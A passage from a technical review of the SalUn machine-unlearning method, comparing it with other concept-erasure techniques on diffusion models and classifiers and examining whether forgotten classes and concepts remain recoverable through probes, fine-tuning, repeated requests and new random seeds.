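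| UCE | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 182.01 |
| EraseDiff | 86.67 | 94.03 | 48.48 | 92.42 | 73.91 | 98.93 | 81.42 |

SalUn no longer forgot almost perfectly. About one image in seven still showed the erased style or object, and five of the nine methods erased styles more thoroughly. When SalUn erased an object, though, it retained the other objects and the styles better than any other method. ESD erased somewhat more, but afterwards the classifier recognized little more than half of the other objects and fewer than half of the styles.

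SalUn is fairly fast, taking about 11 minutes per target compared with an hour and 43 minutes for ESD. But it used 30.8 GB of memory, the second-highest of the nine methods, while ESD used 17.8 GB.

#### What the models draw instead

Zhang and colleagues also prompted each model for the object it had been trained to forget and checked how the classifier labeled the images. With ESD, the most common label was usually "sea" or "trees", whichever object was erased. With SalUn, the most common labels were spread over 11 different objects.

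The two losses explain the difference. SalUn trains the model to respond to the erased prompt as it would to another one, so the model learns to draw a different object. Its images keep recognizable outlines and more of the requested style. ESD only trains the model to move away from the erased concept, without giving it a particular object to draw instead. The model then produces textures that look vaguely like waves or foliage, and a classifier that has to choose one of 20 labels picks "sea" or "trees". ESD scored unusually badly at erasing the sea itself because its output still resembled waves.

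SalUn behaves more like the retrained CIFAR-10 model, so someone who asks the generator for the erased object may get a convincing picture of something else.

#### Erasing one combination

A narrower task is to erase a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other pictures in Van Gogh's style. SalUn's unlearning accuracy fell to 42.21% on this task, so more than half of the images still showed the combination. It kept 62.45% of images with other objects in the same style, 70.93% of images with the same object in other styles, and 87.28% of unrelated images.

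ESD reached an unlearning accuracy of 91.42%, but kept only 4.88% of the images in the same style and 14.72% of those with the same object. In effect, it removed Van Gogh-style dogs by erasing nearly all dogs and nearly everything in Van Gogh's style. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because ESD works from a single prompt, which can't specify what to keep. SalUn can specify this with images from the remaining set, but it still didn't erase the combination reliably.

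### Damage outside the remaining set

SalUn is still a common baseline in 2026. For example, in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) compare it with their own method on UnlearnCanvas. Their method changes only the first block of the text encoder, the part of the model that processes the prompt.

The most detailed criticism comes from Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They argue that SalUn's training on the remaining set repairs damage from the forgetting term, but only for the kinds of images in that set. A benchmark that tests the same kinds of images will then overstate how much the model has kept.

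Cheng and colleagues' own method, MiM-MU, uses no remaining data. It trains the model so that its prediction under the erased prompt matches the original model's prediction without a prompt, which is ESD's target with the strength $\eta$ set to zero. On UnlearnCanvas, SalUn has the best average over the six accuracy scores, 92.77% against 89.42% for MiM-MU, but Cheng and colleagues reuse the 2024 scores for SalUn, so this isn't a second measurement. MiM-MU has the better FID, 49.14 against 61.05.

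To test images outside the benchmark, they used captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They also reported the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt (higher is better).

| Model | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 37.31 | 0.2780 |
| SalUn | 49.74 | 0.2761 |
| MiM-MU | 34.42 | 0.2780 |

SalUn made the images clearly worse as measured by FID, which supports the criticism. Cheng and colleagues also show examples in which the SalUn model's images don't match the prompt, but the CLIP score hardly changed, so this was probably not a general problem.

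Removing nudity carries a similar risk, because the remaining set for that task contained only images of clothed people. The I2P test measured only how much nudity was left, so it could not show damage to other subjects.

Cheng and colleagues tested their argument more directly on closely related categories (dog breeds, flower species and bird species). SalUn's remaining set contained only the nearest neighbors of the erased class.

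| Dataset | Method | Unlearning accuracy | Neighbors kept | Other classes kept | FID, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | SalUn | 95.83% | 35.83% | 65.61% | 54.06 |
| Dogs | MiM-MU | 100.00% | 37.50% | 70.00% | 42.42 |
| Flowers | SalUn | 66.67% | 44.17% | 67.81% | 64.93 |
| Flowers | MiM-MU | 100.00% | 43.33% | 68.54% | 58.51 |
| Birds | SalUn | 91.67% | 78.33% | 68.30% | 42.04 |
| Birds | MiM-MU | 95.83% | 47.50% | 67.42% | 16.30 |

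For the classes outside SalUn's remaining set, the two methods are within five points of each other in accuracy, and SalUn is slightly ahead on birds. But SalUn's FID is worse on all three datasets. Its pictures still show the right flower or bird, but with blurred edges, overly smooth textures and oversaturated colors. Training on the neighbors clearly helped with birds and made little difference with dogs and flowers.

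SalUn did far worse when Cheng and colleagues tried to erase six styles at once. After 30 epochs, its unlearning accuracy was 10.83%, compared with 98.33% for MiM-MU. Cheng and colleagues suggest two possible causes. SalUn computes its mask from the sum of the gradients for all six styles, and gradients that point in opposite directions cancel, so it may freeze weights that matter a lot to one style. The mask also lets only a fixed share of the weights change, and all six styles have to share them.

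The first explanation is plausible, but the second is less convincing because half of Stable Diffusion's weights is still a very large number. SalUn also kept almost 99% of the other styles and objects in this test, which suggests that training barely changed the model. A higher learning rate or a smaller $\beta$ might have produced more forgetting, but also some damage to the other styles and objects.

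Later work also selects weights by their gradients, but with a different loss from SalUn's. To erase nudity, Xiang and colleagues rank weights by the gradient of their own loss and train only the top 10% within the layers they allow to change. Unlike SalUn's loss, theirs has a specific picture as its target. They add clothes to each nude image, leave the rest unchanged, and train the model to turn the noisy original into the edited version, both with and without the prompt.

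All the Stable Diffusion results for SalUn above come from versions 1.4 and 1.5, which typically take 50 or more steps to make an image. Newer generators can do it in one to four. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested older methods on one of these, SDXL-Turbo. Averaged over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, ESD removed the concept from 73.30% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but from only 28.16% on SDXL-Turbo with four steps. UCE's rate fell from 66.20% to 31.70%. Xiahou and colleagues attribute ESD's decline mainly to its reliance on changes spread over many steps. They did not test SalUn, whose loss also averages over the whole range of noise levels, so it is unclear whether its removal rate would fall as much.

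## Whether the forgotten content is gone

An unlearned model can stop producing the forgotten content while its weights still hold most of what the model learned about it. Nearly all the results so far concern outputs, such as the label a classifier gives or whether a generated image shows nudity. They don't show whether someone with access to the weights could recover the content, or whether it could return by accident. This matters most for privacy requests and for image generators that anyone can download and train further.

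The retrained model is again the standard for comparison. A network trained without airplane images can often learn the class from a few pictures, because much of what it learned from birds and ships also applies to airplanes. The unlearned model therefore counts as retaining content only to the extent that the class is easier to recover from it than from the retrained model.

### A forgotten class inside a classifier

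Most of a classifier's layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers called features, $\phi(x)$, with 512 entries in ResNet-18. The last layer then gives each class $k$ a score, $w_k^\top \phi(x)$, where $w_k$ are that class's weights, and the model picks the class with the highest score. In a well-trained network, the features of all the airplane images lie close together, and the weights for "airplane" point towards the middle of that cluster. Turning those weights away from the cluster is enough to stop the model from answering "airplane", even if the cluster stays intact.

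Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found that SalUn and several similar methods work largely in this way. They froze the features of each unlearned model and tried to recognize the forgotten class in two other ways. The first was a linear probe, a new last layer trained on all the classes, including the forgotten one. The second was a nearest-centre test, which averages the features of each class and assigns an image to the class with the closest average. The table shows percent accuracy on the forgotten class after the models were made to forget one class of CIFAR-10.

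| Model | Normal output | Linear probe | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 77.35 | 47.06 |

A model unlearned with SalUn matches the retrained model exactly on the usual measure, but its features are almost as good as the original model's for recognizing the forgotten class.

Gao and colleagues also ran SalUn with every layer frozen except the last. This model also scored 0% on the forgotten class, and it scored 93.38% on the others, slightly better than ordinary SalUn's 93.19%. Its features are exactly those of the original model, so a model can reach perfect unlearning accuracy without any change to its features. In another experiment, they set each class's last-layer weights equal to its average features, so that unlearning could no longer turn the weights away from the cluster. With this restriction,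 the model still classified 78.07% of the forgotten class correctly after SalUn.

The results are less clear on CIFAR-100. For a single forgotten class, the linear probe scored 77.80% on SalUn's features and 85.20% on the retrained model's, so by that test SalUn retained less information about the class than retraining did. The nearest-centre test gave the opposite result, with 85.60% for SalUn and 70.40% for the retrained model. With ten forgotten classes, both tests recovered more from SalUn. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also reports that on CIFAR-10, a linear probe can easily recover the forgotten class after several methods that reduce accuracy on it to 0%.

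A relearning attack tries to make the model itself recognize the class again, rather than adding a new classifier as a probe does. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies two such attacks to ten classes on which SalUn had reduced accuracy to 0%. They brought accuracy back to 41% and 36% on average, with results ranging from 15% to 72%. The same attacks restored accuracy to 58% and 82% after boundary shrinking, an older method, so SalUn's forgetting was incomplete but harder to reverse.

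### Whether the choice of weights matters

Habbati and colleagues found that a random mask leaves a class just as recoverable as SalUn's mask does. They compared three versions of unlearning that differed only in the mask. One used SalUn's mask, one used a random mask of the same size, and one let every weight change. All three started from the same trained ResNet-18 and used the same random-label loss, learning rate and ten epochs of training. They repeated the comparison for all ten CIFAR-10 classes and with three random seeds.

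All three versions reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%. Habbati and colleagues checked what information about it remained by averaging the features of five images from the class and running a nearest-centre test on other images from the class.

| Model | Forgotten class recovered |
|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% |
| Random mask | 93.9% |
| No mask | 93.6% |
| Retrained model | 41.5% |
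| Untrained network | 25.5% |

The untrained network shows how high a score simple colors and textures can produce without any learning. The three unlearned models score about 52 points higher than the retrained one and differ from each other by less than a point.

Habbati and colleagues used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can't establish that methods are equal. It may miss a difference because there is too little data. They decided in advance that a difference of less than five percentage points would be too small to matter, because results already varied by three or four points between seeds. They then ran two one-sided tests, one for whether SalUn's mask was at least five points worse than the alternative and one for whether it was at least five points better. They rejected both possibilities for every pair of versions (p < 0.001). Linear probes gave the same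 result, with differences of at most 0.2 points.

The result also held when the mask selected weights by Fisher information, which averages the squares of the gradients instead of taking the size of the average gradient. The recovery rate with this mask was 93.4%.

### Why the masks gave the same result

Habbati and colleagues offer two explanations, and neither is entirely convincing.

Habbati and colleagues conclude that SalUn selects largely the same weights whichever class it has to forget. They measured the overlap between two masks as the number of weights that both select, divided by the number that at least one selects. Identical masks score 1, and two random masks that each select half of the weights score about 0.333. Masks for different CIFAR-10 classes had an average overlap of 0.397. The overlap between a class's mask and one computed from the remaining set was almost the same,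 at 0.395.

This seems to misread the numbers. An overlap of 0.397 means that about 57% of the weights in one mask are also in the other, when chance alone would give 50%. The masks for two classes are nearly as different as two random masks. They could differ because each one picks out weights that matter to its own class, or because much of the selection is noise. Comparing masks from two halves of the same class would help distinguish these explanations. The recovery experiment doesn't depend on the answer, though, since it shows directly that replacing SalUn's mask with a random one makes no difference.

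The other explanation is that most of the gradient is in the network's late layers. ResNet-18 has an initial layer, four blocks of further layers and a final layer that scores the classes. On CIFAR-10, before any masking, the last two blocks and the final layer contained about 92% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values). Habbati and colleagues argued that every mask therefore leaves most of the update in these layers. When they compared each layer's output before and after unlearning, the early and middle layers had changed little, and the last block had changed a lot under all three versions.

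But those late layers also hold about 94% of ResNet-18's weights, so a gradient spread evenly over the network would have about the same share of its energy there. On CIFAR-100, the late layers had only 81% of the gradient energy. The gradient is therefore concentrated in the late layers mostly because most of the weights are there.

Habbati and colleagues then tested their explanation by freezing the last block and the final layer, which left only 24.8% of the weights free to change. If forgetting depended on those late layers, it should have failed, but accuracy on the forgotten class fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs on the two datasets. Changes to the early layers were enough to cause forgetting because they alter what reaches the frozen layers. Habbati and colleagues accept that this refutes part of their explanation.

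The late layers mattered for one of the measurements. On CIFAR-100, the nearest-centre test recovered 59.0% of the forgotten class when the last block was frozen, compared with 25.5% after ordinary SalUn. The linear probe recovered almost the same share in both cases (92.2% and 92.5%). Changing the late layers can therefore break up the cluster enough to make the nearest-centre test fail while leaving the class just as easy to separate from the others, so checking a model with only that test could be misleading.

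#### Limits of the evidence

On CIFAR-100, the nearest-centre test recovered 25.5% of the forgotten class from both SalUn and the retrained model, so it found no leftover knowledge. However, the test could detect little, because even the untrained network scored 22.4%. Linear probes have the opposite problem and score high on everything. On CIFAR-10, Habbati and colleagues' probe recognized 98.0% of the forgotten class from SalUn's features, but also 91.8% from those of a model that had never seen the class, so a high probe score alone is weak evidence that a model remembers anything.

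The strongest evidence is therefore the 52-point gap in the nearest-centre test on CIFAR-10. This gap may be somewhat inflated, because Habbati and colleagues trained the original models for 182 epochs and the retrained ones for only 40, and longer training tends to pull each class into a tighter cluster. But Gao and colleagues found a gap of about 47 points with their own retrained models, so the basic result seems solid.

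Neither study covers the forgetting of randomly chosen images, where the mask made a large difference to the membership test in Fan and colleagues' ablation. Habbati and colleagues say they don't dispute SalUn's reported output-level results, and they didn't test diffusion models.

### Concepts that return after fine-tuning

People who download an image generator often fine-tune it on their own pictures. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that such fine-tuning can undo concept erasure even when the new pictures don't show the erased concept. They call the effect concept resurgence.

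In their main experiment, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. Before and after the fine-tuning, they prompted the model for the erased people and counted how often a face-recognition program identified them. In other tasks, they erased Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), and unsafe content (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment). The table gives the percentage of images that showed the erased content before and after fine-tuning. The MACE method combines edits calculated with a formula with some training.

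| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

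The celebrity result is strong evidence that SalUn had hidden the faces instead of removing them. The fine-tuning pictures didn't include the erased people, so the information about their faces must have still been in the weights.

SalUn's other results are harder to interpret. Iron Man reappeared in a tenth of the images, but the error range was almost seven points either way. SalUn had mostly failed to erase the objects and the unsafe content before fine-tuning began, so there was little erasure to undo. Its score for the objects also had a stated range of plus or minus 53 points between runs, which suggests that erasure worked in some runs and not in others. SalUn did far better with single objects in Fan and colleagues' tests, and different settings could explain part of the difference.

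The fine-tuning pictures were harmless but not entirely unrelated. They were portraits, sketches and paintings of famous people, with captions such as "A portrait of [name]", and the test used prompts of the same form. This kind of training may restore the general link between a celebrity's name and face. The case is also realistic, because a user who fine-tunes a model on some celebrities may well ask it for others.

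UCE hardly changed, even though Suriyakumar and colleagues tested it harder by fine-tuning all of its weights. For the other methods they used LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices. They suspect that UCE resists fine-tuning because it redirects a name to a more general idea, such as "a celebrity". But in the standard UnlearnCanvas tests, UCE kept far less of the other styles and objects than SalUn did.

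Suriyakumar and colleagues also checked whether erased objects appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as an automobile in response to "airplane". After fine-tuning, this never happened with SalUn in 2,000 prompts. This favors SalUn only slightly, because the rate was below 0.8% for every method.

#### The overlap argument

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyze a simple diffusion model in which a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise $\epsilon$. The prediction is $Wx_t$, where $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ is the noisy image and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original image $x_0$ remains.

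Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of directions that represent the erased concept, and $\mathcal{S}$ the directions in which the fine-tuning data pushes the model. $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the operation that keeps only the part of something that lies in $\mathcal{C}$. Perfect erasure means that $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, so the model predicts nothing in those directions. Suriyakumar and colleagues then derive a lower bound on how strongly fine-tuning pushes the model back into them:

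$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}} \nabla_W L_t \rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $L_t$ is the training loss at step $t$, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$. If pictures of other people push the model partly in directions it also used for the erased person, fine-tuning on them will begin to restore that person. A second bound shows that even a weak push can cause a large change when the fine-tuning images vary little in the erased directions. The loss is then fairly flat in those directions, so training has to move the weights further to reach the minimum.

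Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. The bound doesn't quite support this, because $\gamma$ is the *smallest* overlap of any direction in $\mathcal{S}$. If a single fine-tuning direction has no overlap with $\mathcal{C}$, then $\gamma$ is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any resurgence. The argument also applies to every method that erases a concept perfectly, so it can't explain why UCE held up so much better than the others. It is best taken as a plausible account of how harmless pictures can bring back a concept, and it is unclear how far it applies to real, nonlinear networks.

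### Repeated requests and new random seeds

Further *unlearning* can also bring erased content back. In UnlearnCanvas, Zhang and colleagues had each method erase six styles one after another, to mimic requests arriving over time. SalUn's unlearning accuracy for the first style fell from 84% at the start to 64% after the sixth request, and for the second style it fell from 81% to 61%. This is not very surprising, because SalUn's loss for a new request contains nothing that keeps the earlier styles erased.

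The damage to everything else also built up. The share of other styles and objects that the classifier still recognized fell from 85% to 60%. That was still one of the two best results, and several methods ended below 15%. UCE kept all six styles erased, but recognition of the rest fell to 11%.

Deliberate attacks were more damaging still, and the unlearning accuracy of all nine methods fell below 60% when Zhang and colleagues used adversarial prompts.

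A concept may also reappear without an attack or further training. Most evaluations fix the random seed, and with it the starting noise, for each prompt. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested models that were supposed to have forgotten nudity on 200 prompts, with 20 different seeds each. They counted how often the other seeds produced nudity from prompts that had produced none with the fixed seed.

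| Method | Nudity with new seeds | All failures in 4,000 images | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 3,408 | 17.83 | 0.2471 |
| SalUn | 1% | 88 | 22.97 | 0.2000 |
| ESD | 7% | 510 | 18.49 | 0.2214 |
| MACE | 22% | 1,235 | 18.82 | 0.2440 |
| UCE | 25% | 1,339 | 18.12 | 0.2411 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 55% | 3,245 | 17.71 | 0.2401 |

SalUn was easily the most reliable of the existing methods in this test, which agrees with Fan and colleagues' own results on nudity. But it also had the worst image quality and the worst match between image and prompt, as measured by CLIP score. Komaei Koma and colleagues computed this score on prompts close to the erased concept but without the explicit words, such as "a person" instead of "a nude person". SalUn's low score therefore suggests that it damaged the model's ability to draw ordinary people.

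Such a large loss doesn't seem to be necessary. Komaei Koma and colleagues concentrated the training of another erasure method, ACE, on the starting noise most likely to produce nudity. The resulting model failed in 60 of the 4,000 images, fewer than SalUn, and its CLIP score of 0.2428 was close to the original model's.
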